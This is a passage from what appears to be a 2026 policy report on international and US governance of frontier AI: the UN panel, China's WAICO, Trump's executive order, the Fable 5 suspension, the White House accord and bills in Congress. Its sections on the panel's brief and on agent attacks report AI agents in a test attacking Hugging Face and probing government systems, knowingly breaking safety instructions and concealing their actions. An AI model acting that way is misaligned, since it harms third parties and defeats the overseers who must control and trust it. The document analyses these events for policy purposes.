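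They also estimated how long each task would take to set up. Regular scientific assessments would need 6 to 12 months, and common standards 12 to 24 months. Negotiating treaties or other frameworks would take two to three years. Enforcement, verification and an emergency capacity with "off-switches" would each take more than three years. On that timetable, even a decision in early 2024 would not have produced working inspections before 2027.

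In its interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body called for new supervisory functions and a new organisation to carry them out. Its final report, in September 2024, was more modest. The body recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, an exchange for technical standards, a framework for training data, and a network and a fund to help countries that lacked expertise or computing power. A small office in the UN Secretariat would connect these efforts. The members discussed an international agency at some length but did not "currently recommend establishing" one.

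Part of their reason was that large international institutions are hard to build. They had also chosen to concentrate on near-term risks, and thought governments needed a shared scientific understanding before they could agree on a response. They were also concerned about representation, because 118 of the UN's 193 member states were party to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Only seven countries, all rich, were party to all seven. Other countries might have seen an agency designed by those seven as an exclusive group with inspection powers.

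The members also doubted that nuclear weapons and aviation were useful precedents for regulating AI. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, but the members expected AI weapons to be neither. That argument is weaker for the largest training runs. Unlike general-purpose AI, aviation already had national authorities to apply international rules, and its civilian uses are easy to separate from military ones.

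The Advisory Body named three conditions that might justify a stronger institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. The first was the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain. The second was the deployment of systems that could not be traced to any person, company or state. The third was evidence that AI was developing qualities that suggested "superintelligence", which the members did not see in the systems of 2024. Such an agency might set safety standards, investigate incidents, check whether countries were meeting their obligations and coordinate emergency responses.

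These conditions would be difficult to apply. A government that wanted an agency could find a "prospect" of uncontrollable AI in many laboratory experiments, while one that opposed it could dismiss the same experiments as artificial. The members did not specify a test or say who should decide whether a condition was met. They also recognised that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge. To reduce that risk, they suggested that the scientific panel could commission research on when an agency would be needed, and that governments could use the policy dialogue to tell one another about serious incidents.

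### The panel and the dialogue

In September 2024, governments agreed to create both bodies as part of a wider agreement called the Global Digital Compact. Settling the terms took almost another year. The UN General Assembly adopted them without a vote on 26 August 2025, in the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their independence, and members must keep those disclosures up to date.

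The panel's job is to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It publishes a summary report each year and shorter briefs when it considers them necessary. The reports should be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe the likely effects of a measure but should not tell governments to adopt it. In these respects it resembles the Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues outlined in 2023. The panel has no right to inspect a company or see an unreleased model. The resolution also excludes military AI, as did the civilian certification scheme of Trager and colleagues.

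The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Five-minute speeches from all 193 member states would alone take about 16 hours. Participants can discuss safety, human rights, open-source AI and help for developing countries, but they do not negotiate binding rules. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary.

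The General Assembly gave the panel and the Dialogue less than the Advisory Body had suggested. The Dialogue meets once a year instead of twice. The Assembly did not create an AI office, and it asked the Secretary-General to find staff for the panel "within existing resources". It also did not ask the panel to report on whether the conditions for an agency had been met. Governments may reconsider both bodies when they review the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. Before then, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue are supposed to seek agreement among governments on priorities for international AI governance, which is the closest the resolution comes to a process for creating something stronger.

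The panel first met on 3 March 2026. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa became its co-chairs. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the members first met in person in Madrid in April and scheduled the launch of a preliminary report for 1 July. In an interview reproduced in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Bengio said that science could not rule out more capable AI causing catastrophic harm, either on its own or through misuse.

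The first full Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired it with Egriselda López of El Salvador, said beforehand that frontier developers were concentrated in two countries and that developing countries feared they could not catch up. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists several initiatives that Guterres announced at the meeting, including a child safety pledge, a scheme to make AI's environmental effects more transparent, a fund and a network for building expertise. The fund and the network resemble two of the Advisory Body's recommendations. They may matter a great deal to a country without reliable internet access, but none of these four initiatives would let anyone examine a frontier developer.

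### Independent of whom?

The case for a panel without powers depends on whether people believe its findings. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026, argues that the science loses credibility if governments have too much influence, but that governments may ignore the findings if they have none. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he knew the arguments well but had also been on one side of them.

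Governments help choose the climate panel's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, so a full assessment takes six to seven years. But a government that has approved a summary will find it awkward to reject the findings later. The AI panel reports every year and does not need that approval. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and more influence over who joined it, while richer countries opposed any channel for political pressure. Yearly reports suit a technology that changes quickly, and the lack of government approval should make them more candid, though it also makes them easier for governments to reject.

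Almost everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of the big technology companies, which fund much AI research. Yet four of its forty members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Four people cannot outvote the rest, and a panel with no one from industry would know less about how companies build their models. The greater weakness is that the panel reviews existing research, so even impartial members cannot assess an unfavourable result that a company never publishes. Unlike a regulator with a legal right to information, the panel cannot require the company to disclose it.

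Governments also wanted to protect the panel from the UN, where agencies compete for money and authority over AI, so they limited the UN's role mostly to administration and spread the support work among several agencies. But the resolution did not specify how the panel would adopt its rules of procedure. The Council on Foreign Relations says this was because governments could not agree on anything more detailed. In the climate panel, all member governments meet to decide such rules, including how to handle conflicts of interest.

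### The brief on AI agents

The panel's first brief, published on 21 September 2026, is the best evidence so far of what such a body can do. It covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and followed a test in which OpenAI's agents attacked the online platform Hugging Face. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reproduces the UN's account of the brief.

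Bengio explained that researchers had long expected a loss of control to require three things: a goal that people did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed the system to do so. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel found that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. More fundamentally, it warned that current training methods can produce agents that pursue goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Safeguards designed today might fail once agents could understand and plan around them.

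This helps governments without their own testers, which get an explanation within about two months from experts chosen from around the world instead of having to rely on the company involved. The brief also reviews measures that officials might adapt from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, including incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards. The panel did not present these as a complete answer, and one of its members, Qinghua Lu, warned that they might not be enough as agents became more capable and harder to monitor.

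Briefs are quicker to produce than the annual report, but they get less scientific scrutiny. The panel claimed that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling", which is a broad conclusion to draw from a single incident, even with wider research behind it. The panel also had no power to act on its findings. It could not require OpenAI to change how it trained its agents, or find out whether another developer had the same problem. It could give governments a reason to act, but the next Dialogue was not due until May 2027.

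The brief also provides at least some evidence for the Advisory Body's first condition, a prospect of uncontrollable AI, because it describes agents that bypass safeguards and conceal their actions. No one was responsible for deciding whether the condition had been met. An advocate of a global agency could reasonably argue that it had, and an opponent could reply that the safeguards in the test were poor and that better ones might have worked.

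### China's organisation in Shanghai

While the UN was setting up its panel, China proposed its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. WAICO's purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

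SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists three priorities for WAICO in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026): training people and widening access to AI in developing countries, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work on AI. A Council of members will make decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. Safety is one of WAICO's general aims, but none of the three priorities involves testing frontier models or inspecting their developers. Despite its name and treaty status, WAICO is therefore much closer to a development agency than to an IAEA for AI.

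Eight more countries had joined by the time SESEC compiled its list of 37. Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and they include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa and Iran. The Business Times' *Waico* reports that no member of the G7 or the European Union was among the original signatories, and none is on the longer list either. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, is therefore not a member.

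In November, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China had become the first of the founding members, by then 38, to approve the agreement, and that WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month.

WAICO does not openly compete with the UN. Guterres attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of an initiative China proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and had an interest in quoting him, but his presence suggests that he did not see the organisation as a threat. It may be a useful addition for many poorer countries, since the UN's fund and network were new and China can supply models, training and equipment.

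The two do overlap in helping countries build expertise, though, and a ministry with few AI specialists may have to choose which meetings to attend. Standards are a more serious matter. SESEC asks whether WAICO, whose members mostly have limited technical capacity, will allow real variety or lead them to adopt Chinese standards in practice. If they adopted Chinese standards, a later global regulator would have to reconcile two established sets of rules. WAICO could also weaken any scheme that punished countries by withholding chips and AI services, because a country shut out by one group might get them from the other.

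## Oversight without a regulator is tested in 2026

No global body could give orders to AI developers in 2026, so much depended on what the US government could do without a dedicated AI regulator. It offered companies a voluntary review at the start of June, forced one of them to withdraw two models ten days later, and ended the year with promises from six companies.

### The executive order of June

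In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of a model called Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that this alarmed some officials in Donald Trump's administration, which had tried to minimise regulation. An early draft of an executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with an advanced model before its release. Mondaq reports that Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it. He said he was worried about weakening American companies' lead over China.

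Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, was milder. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide how strong a model's hacking abilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. Officials may help to choose those partners. One clause rules out using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

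The administration had reasonable grounds for a short review. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, argued that companies could fit 30 days around their other preparations without delaying a release. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the review was meant for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for every small upgrade. This limit avoids one of the main problems with licensing, the need to approve constant updates. A voluntary scheme was also quick to set up, since officials had 60 days to design it, whereas compulsory rules would have had to come from Congress.

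But a developer could decline to take part, and 30 days might be too short to find a serious problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises both concerns and adds that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract hackers. The order provided no new money. It also covered only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would escape review if it was poor at hacking.

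Officials finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Conner asked whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. If it did, Britain's testing institute could lose the access it depends on. Officials have good reason to keep the tests secret, as Britain's institute did with its methods, but secrecy about the procedure is much harder to justify because outsiders then can't tell whether officials treat all companies alike.

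### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a week after Trump signed the order. The US government, Britain's institute and several private groups had already helped to test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Then researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly found a way around the safeguards. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the treasury secretary about this, and senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

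On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

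The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Sacks said that the technique could make a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. It said the flaws it had seen the technique find were few, minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The government published no findings, so outsiders could not determine who was right.

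Lutnick's department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that none had been as broad. One of the provisions the letter cited concerns military-intelligence uses in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, yet the letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

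It is also doubtful that using an AI model counts as an export. Suppose a French engineer in Boston asks Fable to check a program. If Anthropic gave her controlled source code, the law would treat this as an export to France, even though she never left Boston. But she only sends a question and gets an answer, and the model's weights stay on Anthropic's computers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and said that potential access alone does not release a technology.

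The government could answer that a foreign laboratory might collect enough of Fable's replies to train a similar model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests another argument, that some replies may themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed for a cyberattack. That would justify blocking dangerous replies, but would justify blocking every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters did not work. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible, while the Harvard essay is more sceptical. The first case to raise the question ended without a ruling on it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once it had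 access again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter that cut off a model used by millions of people, and that they did not have to. S&P Global (2026) contrasts this with an ordinary application for an export licence, which the State, Defense and Energy departments also examine. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, and referred questions about it to CAISI, the American testing centre. He did not say what the evaluation had found.

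There was no set procedure for lifting the controls either. Lau and colleagues describe an early demand that Anthropic guarantee nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models, a guarantee security experts thought might be impossible. After two weeks of negotiation, Commerce let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5. It withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June. By then Anthropic had blocked the technique that started the dispute and, according to a letter from Lutnick described by DW, promised to look for security problems proactively. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments.

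In the same week, the White House persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted organisations, which the company had not planned. When a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal". Companies could still legally refuse a review under the June order, but they had good reason to fear the consequences.

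### Whether the suspension supports a regulator

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, uses the episode to argue for an agency created by Congress. It would review frontier models for 30 days before release. If someone later reported an urgent danger, it would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. An independent body would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to explain its decision in writing within 30 days. If the agency missed a deadline, the order would lapse. The company could challenge the decision in court.

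Under this procedure, the agency could have tested Amazon's claim over the weekend of 13 June. If Anthropic was right, the agency would have told Anthropic to fix the flaw and monitor for similar attempts, and Fable would have stayed online. If the technique offered moderate help to criminals, the agency could have restricted access to certain users and required better records. It would have limited the model to a controlled group only if the danger was serious. The law did not give officials this range of options in June, and they chose a measure that cut off people using the model for ordinary work.

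But a pre-release review might not have prevented the dispute, because the government had helped test Fable before its launch. The emergency procedure in Rasser's plan is more useful, but it would not guarantee a shorter suspension, since a temporary order could last up to 30 days and Fable was unavailable for 18. A 72-hour check would also need many more specialists. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, and cites an estimate that an adequately equipped centre would cost $84 million a year.

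R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that all software has flaws that need fixing, and that the government has now given itself a way to switch off any model without published criteria, which a later administration could use against any company it disliked. The article also objects that the government imposed no similar controls on GPT-5.5, although the same technique reportedly worked on it.

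The fear of political misuse is well founded. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In August a federal judge called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Her ruling did not concern the export letter, and a separate case about the Pentagon's label was still pending. But defence secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June controls, and critics could reasonably suspect that the earlier dispute had influenced the decision to impose them. The government may still have had a sound technical case, and a written finding would have established whether it did.

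Rasser answers the common worry about regulatory capture by pointing out that, in June, one company's private report to a cabinet member led to restrictions on another company. He is right that officials can be open to influence even when there is no agency. A new agency could also be influenced, so he would give its leaders fixed, staggered terms and fund it from the federal budget instead of company fees.

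On balance, the suspension is a good argument for set procedures, because the government already had the power to stop a model, or at least acted as if it did. Refusing to create a regulator would leave that power unchanged, but creating one would not be enough, since Commerce could still send another letter. Congress would also have to make the new procedure the only way to restrict a model for safety reasons, and limit the use of export controls accordingly.

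### The attacks by AI agents

The attack on Hugging Face that prompted the UN panel's first brief took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that agents from its own test were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

The June order was of little use here because it offered the government access to a model before release but did not require developers to monitor their agents during internal tests or report what the agents did. Fortune reported that OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their accounts on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had also probed US government sites over the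 summer. Australia's government also received late notice of an incident involving the portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme.

A legal duty to report would have been of limited help in the Hugging Face case. If developers had to report incidents to a regulator within 72 hours of discovering them, OpenAI's deadline would have been 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. Rules on how to isolate agents and monitor them during tests might have prevented the attack or exposed it sooner, particularly if inspectors had checked the arrangements beforehand. After 20 July a regulator could have demanded the records at once and asked other developers whether they had the same weakness.

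A reporting deadline would be more valuable once a developer knows what has happened and the victim does not. But requiring the developer to inform an American agency would not, by itself, have ensured that Australia was told. The law would also have to require the developer to notify the affected organisation, or the agency would need an arrangement for warning foreign governments. Executive Order 14409 contains neither provision.

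### The accord and the task force

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models. The companies promised to monitor what their models could do, set up internal teams to do this, work with independent outside auditors and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

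The following month Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to coordinate federal work so that the United States stays ahead in AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report. This differs from a regulator's job and could conflict with it. If an auditor found a fault that would delay an important American model by three months, a body responsible for keeping the country's lead would have a reason to play the fault down.

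Members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company would set up its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. It would also announce how it planned to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", a phrase that fits the summer's attacks. By 31 January 2027 it would have minimum standards for its internal controls, and a committee of its board would aim to meet and review whether the company had kept to the accord.

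The timetable allows four months from signature to the first board reviews, much less time than Congress would probably have needed to pass a law and staff an agency. The dates also make it possible to notice if a company does nothing. The accord may have some indirect legal effect as well. Arnold & Porter expect such commitments to shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. For example, if a developer without an outside auditor caused serious damage, a victim's lawyer might point to the six developers that had promised to hire one.

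The main weakness is that each company hires its own auditor, writes its own standards and reviews its own compliance. If an auditor reports that a company cannot reliably contain its agents, the board committee can tell managers to stop the work, but the accord gives no one else that power. The White House's account of the December meeting mentioned no penalties and no duty to publish the auditors' findings. These promises could be a useful first draft of legal duties, and several of the bills then before Congress addressed similar issues.

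### What surveys have asked about regulation

Surveys show that many people want AI regulated, but few of the questions distinguish support for a new agency from support for stronger rules in general. Two British research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, came close in *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), when they asked 4,010 people in Britain who should be most responsible for making sure that AI is used safely. An independent regulator was the most common choice, at 41 percent. People who chose it did not necessarily want a regulator only for AI, and the survey took place just before the release of ChatGPT.

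The two institutes published a second survey in 2025, with 3,513 respondents across the United Kingdom. Seventy-two percent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in the first survey. Eighty-eight percent thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. The question did not cover cost, delay or who would decide that the risk was serious, so respondents could think the power important and still object to the way Commerce treated Fable 5.

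In the United States, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and published the results in April 2025. It asked whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent chose not far enough and 21 percent chose too far. This wording is better balanced because it includes both concerns, but the answers don't show whether people want a new agency, more work by existing ones or a right to sue.

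An exit poll on AI has further limits. Interviewers question people who have just voted, so the results can show whether, for example, Republican and Democratic voters differ over stricter rules, but not what people who stayed at home think. A poll may also find that most voters want AI regulated without showing that the issue changed any votes, since many would have chosen the same candidate anyway. Results for small groups are less precise. With 200 respondents in a group, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points even in a simple random sample, so 54 percent support for a new agency would not establish that a majority of the group wanted one.

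## National regulators proposed and at work at the end of 2026

No public body could make the companies that signed the White House accord keep their promises. Several bills before Congress in 2026 would create such a body or give an existing department new powers. Their sponsors disagreed about where to put the regulator, how easily it could stop a model, and whether states could keep stricter rules. The European Commission's AI Office had already gained the power to enforce its rules.

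### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In early June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Lau and colleagues. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would also put CAISI, the American testing centre, into law and authorise $100 million a year for it. The centre would evaluate models and write voluntary standards.

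Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labour groups. House Democrats' commission on AI declined to support it because it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model by the time of its release. It must also tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control.

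A developer enters the middle tier if, over three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must then register, publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has. The top tier begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. These companies must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department, which reports at least every six months on whether their safety measures are adequate. If a company followed a poor framework, the auditor would have to report that it had complied, but the evaluator should report that the framework was not good enough.

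The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators rather than developers, so nobody would need permission to train or release a model. In this respect it resembles Ball's private regulators, but top-tier companies could not opt out. A new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department would write the rules and license the evaluators. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

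Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, which would give the work to an Office of AI Security within the department. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

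### Rival designs

Anthropic privately gave members of Congress its own bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each company. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The bill would probably cover the same firms as Anthropic's June policy framework, which applies to developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly research budget exceeds $1 billion.

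The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, goes much further. According to The Standard, it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause development of any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same as the European threshold. The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The bill would also prohibit superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses people in most fields or can destroy or disempower humanity.

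Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would have NIST, the federal standards institute, lead a process to test and verify models, and would ban software designed to get around their safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a separate outline in November.

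| Proposal | Firms or systems covered | Main powers | Location | Penalties | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Largest frontier developers | Audits twice a year, incident reports | Federal regulators, with CAISI as tester | Up to $1 million a day | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Commerce Department | Usually up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million and possible prison for defying an emergency order | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
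| Trahan's revision | Full text unpublished | Adds audits of recursive self-improvement and wider incident reporting | Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department | Full text unpublished | Keeps stricter state laws |
| SAFE AI Act, Warner's version | Not reported | Testing and verification | NIST | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Largest developers, by model size and by AI revenue or research spending | Outside evaluation, incident reports, court order to halt a model | Commerce Department and a federal court | Not reported | Overrides some laws on risk disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
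| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | Pause, safety rules, ban on superintelligence | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Fines, up to 20 years in prison, 10-year ban from the industry | Not reported |

Other bills deal with one part of the problem. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a Republican bill that would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and similar events to the Commerce Department.

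### A danger found one week before release

Suppose one of the largest developers plans to release a model on 8 March 2027. On 1 March its outside evaluator finds that the model can attack a regional power grid without human help and cause more than $1 billion of damage. What happens next depends on which bill Congress has passed.

Under the FRONTIER Act, once the evaluator finds that a risk is imminent, it has at most 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The secretary can serve a provisional order the day after the referral, and the order takes effect at once. The secretary must consult the under secretary but doesn't need their agreement. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip that step if the danger is too close. The order could also be limited, for example by allowing vetted power companies to use the model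 while keeping it from the public.

The developer would then have until 15 March to ask for a hearing. If it asked on the last day, the secretary would have to decide by 14 April. The provisional order would lapse five days later, on 19 April, 45 days after it began. To keep the model off the market, the secretary would have to issue a final order, with written findings, within those five days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after making new findings.

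A court could review the final order, but it could review the provisional one only if the developer brought a constitutional claim. The developer might therefore lose six weeks of sales before a judge examined the evidence, compared with the 18 days that Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable. But it would at least know the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and the government would have to justify the order at the hearing. If the developer met the conditions sooner, the secretary would have to lift the order.

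Now suppose the company's own testers find the danger. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident covers harm that has already happened, but not a worrying test result. The developer would have to disclose its risk assessment in its report on the model, which is not due until the day of release. A top-tier developer's evaluator might find the result sooner, because it can ask for any records it reasonably needs. A smaller developer would have no such evaluator. The secretary could still stop its model, but might not know there was a reason to. Congress could close this gap by requiring developers, before releasing a model, to report any test that shows a catastrophic risk.

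Anthropic's bill would also give the outside evaluator 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to prepare a case and persuade a judge before Monday. This might be fast enough, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day in urgent cases. Requiring a judge's approval would better protect a company against a mistaken or politically motivated official. But if the judge wanted more evidence and the company published the model's weights on Monday, a later order could not recover the copies.

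FedScoop's summary of the draft Great American AI Act and the one by Lau and colleagues describe audits, reports and fines, but no power to stop a release, so the government might again have to rely on persuasion or an export-control letter. Under Warner's version of the SAFE AI Act, NIST's process could confirm the danger, but Crowell & Moring's short description does not explain whether a failed test would block the release. Moran's bill would allow the company to report on 8 March itself, and the shutdown power in Lieu's bill would apply only after an incident.

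If the pause were still in force, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make the release illegal, and nobody would have to prove that this model was dangerous. After the pause, whether the release was legal would depend on rules that the new department had not yet written.

### Objections to the American designs

The FRONTIER Act gives the under secretary many duties but few resources. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists duties that include writing rules, licensing evaluators, receiving confidential reports and reviewing thresholds. The July text sets no budget for this work and authorises fees only to cover the cost of registration. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days. Trahan's plan for a proper office is an improvement, but without enough specialists the office would still have to trust the evaluators it was supposed to supervise.

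Congress has been cautious about paying for expertise even when it agrees on the need for it. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year, about a quarter of the estimate that Rasser cited. Obernolte called the $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

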